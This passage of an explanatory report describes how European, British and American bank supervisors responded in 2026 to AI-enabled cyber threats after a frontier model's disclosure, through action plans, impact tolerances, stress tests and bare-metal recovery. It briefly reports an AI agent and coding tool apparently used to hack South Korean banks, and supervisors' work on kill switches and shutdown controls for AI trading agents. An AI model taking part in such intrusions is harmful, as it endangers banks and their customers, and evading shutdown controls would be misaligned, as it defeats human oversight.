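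On the same day, the ECB wrote to the chief executives of the banks it directly supervises. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Claudia Buch (2026), chair of the supervisory board, gave them until 31 October, just under 17 weeks, to submit an action plan with responsibilities, resources and deadlines. In the short term, she wanted banks to install patches faster, monitor their systems more closely and check that suppliers could cope. They were to start with anything reachable from the internet. Longer-term work included replacing outdated systems and improving recovery.

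Under the lead-time rule, a bank should start replacing outdated systems at once because that takes longest, so it should not treat this order as a schedule.

To make room for this work, the ECB moved the deadline for a yearly questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027. The later deadline would help most at banks where the same few specialists had to complete the questionnaire and write the action plan. The ECB also offered to consider, bank by bank, whether to adjust inspections and follow-up work in less urgent areas. The relief was limited because only the questionnaire got a definite new date, and the ECB still expected banks to fix known security weaknesses without delay.

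### Planning without a date

Supervisors could move fairly quickly because they already had a way to plan for disruption without forecasting it. Elderson quotes the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, as telling banks to "assume that disruptions will occur". A bank that does so can work out which services it must restore, and how quickly, without debating when an attack will succeed.

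Capital alone doesn't keep those services running. In 2023 ransomware hit the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets, and disrupted the settlement of trades in US government debt. The bank fell back on manual methods and reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick. If the officer's systems were down and nobody at the payments desk could work by hand, her bank could not make payments, even with the $2 billion of capital.

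British rules make this kind of planning measurable through impact tolerances, each of which is the longest or worst disruption of a service that a firm has decided it can accept. Since March 2022, banks have had to identify their important services and set a tolerance for each. They had until March 2025 to make sure they could stay within those limits during severe but plausible disruptions. Banks set each tolerance assuming the disruption has already happened, so they don't need to know how likely it is.

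Suppose the officer's bank decides that its customers can go two days without payments, but a timed rehearsal shows that restoring the system takes five. Both halves of her team can agree that the bank is three days short, whether they put the yearly chance of a jump at 1 percent or 20, but they still need the odds to decide how much to spend on closing the gap. The bank could also remove the gap by raising its tolerance to five days, though British supervisors can object if an outage that long would cause intolerable harm to customers or endanger the financial system.

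A bank tests itself against severe but plausible scenarios to check that it can stay within its tolerances. The ECB ran such a test on 109 banks in 2024. In the scenario, every preventive measure had failed and an attack had damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. Banks had to explain how they would respond and recover. The ECB examined 28 of them in more depth, including with an actual recovery test.

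The scenario tested what a bank would need after an attack by any model like Mythos, though it didn't mention Mythos itself. Elderson reports that banks had response and recovery plans in place, though some needed to improve them. By June 2026, nearly two years after the test, banks had addressed almost three-quarters of the ECB's findings. That share doesn't show how serious the remaining weaknesses were, because an incomplete document and an unusable backup could each count as one finding.

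A severe but plausible test can leave out a jump if its designers consider one implausible, as Britain's pandemic planners left out a disease that spread differently from influenza. The ECB has tried to widen the range of scenarios. Buch suggested that banks rehearse fast, high-volume attacks, widespread break-ins through unknown flaws, and disruption at a cloud provider.

Reverse stress tests, which work backward from a failure, avoid this problem because nobody has to agree beforehand that any particular cause is plausible. Grant Thornton's *Resilience Redefined*, a consultancy's guide to the ECB's priorities, recommends that banks include these tests in their regular processes.

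The risks such a test can find depend on the failure it starts from. For a 2026 exercise on geopolitical risk, the ECB asked banks to identify events that would reduce their core capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. This works well for finding large financial losses, but a week without payments might reduce capital much less and still drive away customers. The officer should therefore also use the scenario her team has sketched, which starts after five days without payments.

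### Many banks failing at once

Each of these methods can work well for a single bank and still miss a failure that hits many banks at once. Suppose ten banks each have a 1 percent chance a year of a long outage. The chance that all ten have one in the same year is almost zero if the outages are independent, but 1 percent if every outage comes from the same supplier. Each bank would write 1 percent in its risk register in either case.

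Banks can also take longer to recover when they fail together. Suppose each bank needs outside specialists for four days to restore its systems, and there are only enough specialists to help two banks at a time. Any of the ten banks could recover within a five-day tolerance if it were the only one to fail. If all ten failed together, eight would miss the tolerance, and the last two would take 20 days to recover.

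*Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), a July statement by the EU's three financial supervisory authorities (the ESAs), warns that firms often design continuity plans for the failure of one system, but an AI-assisted attack could exploit flaws in several at once. The authorities advised firms to rehearse such failures and protect backups from dangers that threaten the main systems.

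The authorities also asked critical technology suppliers about their preparations, and plan to cover AI-related threats when they examine those suppliers in 2027. Libnanews' *Banks* reports that the ECB's priorities for 2027–29 include a targeted review of banks' dependence on cloud providers, to find out whether banks could maintain or restore critical functions if a provider failed.

Supervisors therefore asked for individual banks' plans before they could examine the shared suppliers in detail. This is understandable, since a bank can start improving its own backups within weeks, but replacing a shared cloud provider may take years. Supervisors already had some information about these suppliers. Since January 2025 an EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, has required financial firms to register their technology contracts, and the authorities published a first list of critical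 suppliers in November 2025.

The Bank of England has studied how AI's effects on markets could cause firms to fail together. In April its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, replied to a parliamentary committee that the Bank and its international partners were simulating when AI trading agents might all behave alike and make a crisis worse, according to The Insider. If many agents sell after the same price fall, their sales push the price down further and can lead more agents to sell. The Bank is looking at whether changing the agents' goals could reduce this effect. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported in July that the Bank was also considering ways to shut such trading down.

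The Bank's scenario analysis also examines a range of outcomes for the wider economy from AI investment and adoption, including a sharp fall in the price of AI-related assets. Large technology companies have so far paid for most AI infrastructure with their own cash and investors' equity, but borrowing is rising fast, so such a fall could do more damage in future. The Bank is also considering firms whose business AI might undermine, and adding AI scenarios to its tests of cyber and operational resilience.

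This adds two risks to the officer's plan that better login systems would not affect. A jump could make some of the bank's borrowers unable to repay, or lower the value of its investments, even if no attacker got into the bank. Breeden had raised the idea of AI stress tests in October 2024, well before Mythos.

### Recovery on separate machines

In October 2026 British supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to examine "bare metal" recovery, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bare-metal system is entirely independent of a bank's main technology and can take over if attackers compromise the main systems. An ordinary backup is little help if attackers also control the machines needed to restore it.

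Two days after that report, Breeden said that banks could no longer assume they would keep attackers out. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026) reports that she wanted recovery options for core services to work from end to end across the financial system. For example, a bank that restores its own payments software still can't send money to other banks if the network connecting them is down.

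These systems are expensive to build and maintain, so a bank has to choose what to copy. Suppose the officer could buy an independent system for urgent payments at $3 million a year, which would prevent a $500 million loss if an attack destroyed both the main systems and the ordinary backups. By the cost-loss rule, it would be worth buying if the yearly chance of such an attack was above 0.6 percent. Copying all the bank's systems might cost $15 million a year and prevent $600 million of losses. The extra $12 million a year would prevent only $100 million more in losses, so the chance would have to be above 12 percent to justify it. With a $10 million cap on precaution, she could afford only the smaller system anyway.

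British authorities plan to work with banks on bare-metal recovery instead of requiring it. This avoids fixing a design in law before anyone knows which designs work. But a bank may spend too little on recovery because its owners don't bear the whole loss if it fails. If the largest banks decline to pay for systems that would protect everyone else, the case for a requirement will be stronger.

Breeden applied the same reasoning to quantum computers. She acknowledged that nobody knows when one will break current encryption, but thought that was no reason to delay preparing. The Bank was already surveying firms on their readiness so it could help plan for the whole system.

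### Unequal access and small banks

The companies that received Mythos in April could start repairing their systems before others had seen the model. Some of those repairs also helped banks without access, because any bank can install an update that fixes a flaw in a common web browser. But only banks with access could use the model to search for flaws in software they had written themselves. JPMorgan could begin that search in April, while many European banks were still trying to get access.

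Restricting access was a sensible way to keep the model from criminals. Anthropic warned that similar capabilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, so a head start for defenders was useful. The objection is that Anthropic's choice of companies left out important banks. In October Khaleej Times reported that limited access had frustrated European banks and regulators, who worried that American banks would also be first to test later models.

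Banks that get access still have some disadvantages. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić argued in a November speech, covered by AWP's *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI*, that attackers might gain an advantage for a while because financial firms may face higher costs and tighter restrictions when they use AI for defence. A bank has to test a repair before installing it in a payments system, whereas a criminal loses little if an attack fails.

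The gap in access seems to have narrowed. The European Banking Authority said financial institutions were already using frontier AI models to look for weaknesses, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026). The Bank of England runs a forum where firms can share what they learn. One of its notes, *Frontier AI*, covers how to design the software around a model so that defenders can use it in a controlled way.

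Small banks have a harder time paying for all this. A security team that costs $2 million a year would take 1 percent of the $200 million profit at the officer's bank, but 20 percent of the profit at a bank that earns $10 million. Elderson acknowledged that small and medium-sized banks may struggle to match larger banks' IT budgets, but did not accept this as a reason for inaction. The ECB's July letter went only to the largest banks, while the ESAs' statement covered firms of every size and advised them to match their measures to their size and risk, from basic automated checks to advanced AI tools.

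A small bank can share the cost by buying services from a large technology company. The ECB said in November that these companies often have privileged access to the strongest models and know how to use them, according to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). Each small bank might then be safer than on its own, but if they all choose the same company, they are more likely to fail together. Smaller banks therefore have a particular reason to practise making urgent payments without their supplier.

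### What preparation had achieved by December

Supervisors had prepared for the general problem before they knew about this model. In November 2025, the ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025) warned of a higher risk of sudden and severe disruptions and called for strong operational resilience. Donnery and Quagliariello (2026) repeated this in January in *Supervisory priorities 2026-28*. The ECB had also been rehearsing its response to a large cyberattack since 2023, including how it would coordinate if its own systems were affected.

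Banks and officials improvised other parts of the response. Officials changed the agenda in Washington at short notice, European banks had to negotiate for access to the model, and the ECB arranged its May meeting and wrote the July letter after the disclosure. In *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026), published that spring, Banco de España thought that a leap in attack tools would require at least a partial reassessment of existing cyber strategies.

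Three months passed between Anthropic's disclosure and the ECB's letter, and almost seven between the disclosure and the deadline for banks' plans. Agreeing on a trigger and drafting a letter in advance might have saved some of that time, but not all of it, because the ECB still had to learn what the model could do. The wait was long compared with how soon some people expected harm. In October, a senior executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banks and markets within six months, according to Khaleej Times.

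The public can't yet judge the October plans. In the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro-area finance ministers on 9 November, Buch said the ECB was assessing them. On 1 December she told the European Parliament that the ECB would review the plans and then share good practice with banks (Canepa and Lauer, 2026, *EZB-Aufseherin Buch warnt vor späteren Folgen des Iran-Kriegs für Banken*). Requiring banks to submit plans is therefore evidence of effort, but not yet of better protection.

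The ECB's yearly review of 108 banks, published on 19 November, found shortcomings in cybersecurity, supplier risk and technology controls at 92 percent of them (Bentzien, 2026, *EZB*). Nearly three-quarters of lenders received poor supervisory scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*).

The 92 percent figure shows that weaknesses were common after years of preparation, but it doesn't show how many banks would fail to recover from an attack. It also doesn't measure the response to Mythos, because it didn't come from the October plans. In the same review, the ECB imposed new corrective measures on 78 banks, and the number of these measures fell by about half from the previous year. Reuters' *EZB* (2026) reports Buch's warning that weaknesses in operational resilience still needed attention and that banks had to fix what earlier reviews had found. The drop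 in new measures may reflect fewer new problems or a greater focus on old ones, so it is weak evidence that banks have become safer.

American supervisors were at an earlier stage. In October they were asking banks what limits they placed on AI agents, whether people remained involved in important decisions, and how staff could shut the agents down. They had not yet told banks what to do. Waiting could help them avoid requiring the wrong measures, but it left each bank to decide more of its initial response.

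### Was the alarm overdone?

The ECB's own incident data is the best evidence that the alarm was overdone. CNA reports that malicious acts caused a relatively small share of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks from the start of 2025 to September 2026, and that most of those had little impact. About a fifth of cyber incidents began at outside suppliers. In June, Elderson also said that no cyber incident had threatened the survival of a major bank.

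This quiet record is evidence against the claim that AI had already made banks unsafe. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, because attackers did not have wide access to models like Mythos for most of the period it covers. If the hazard is growing, a serious attack can become more likely even while the record stays quiet. In 2026, supervisors wanted banks to prepare before such models spread.

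In December Buch told Parliament that cyberattacks on euro-area banks had risen markedly over the past year and were now faster and more intense. Longer comparisons are difficult because the EU changed the rules for reporting incidents in 2025. The governor of Cyprus's central bank, Christodoulos Patsalides, cited almost 200 publicly disclosed attacks in the euro area in 2025 that had a political dimension or targeted critical infrastructure, six times as many as in 2022. Those attacks happened before Mythos, so they aren't evidence of its effect.

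Attackers also appear to have used AI against banks. CrowdStrike said in October that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. One case can't show how common such attacks are, but it makes the danger harder to dismiss as hypothetical.

Much of the advice was old. Buch wrote in July that the new models did not create entirely new risks but made existing ones appear faster and on a larger scale. In December she said that what banks needed to do to improve their cybersecurity had not really changed. This supports the criticism that some of the language about a new era was exaggerated. But for many banks the advice was probably worth following however much the new models added to the risk, because knowing which systems they own, installing patches promptly and testing backups would also help against ordinary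 criminals.

That defence does not cover every measure. An independent copy of a bank's systems costs far more than a backup test and might never be used, so a bank could reasonably accept the supervisors' general warning and still conclude that a full bare-metal system costs too much.

The alarm over Mythos also drew attention away from continuing problems at the spring meetings, including the conflict in the Middle East. Canepa and Lauer report Buch's warning that banks might not yet have felt the full effect of higher energy costs from the Iran war, because companies' risk of default can peak about a year after an oil shock. The ECB kept monitoring those risks while it dealt with AI, so there is little sign that it neglected them. The officer's risk team is much smaller, so if she puts her best people on the AI plan, she should check who is watching the bank's loans to companies with large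 energy bills.
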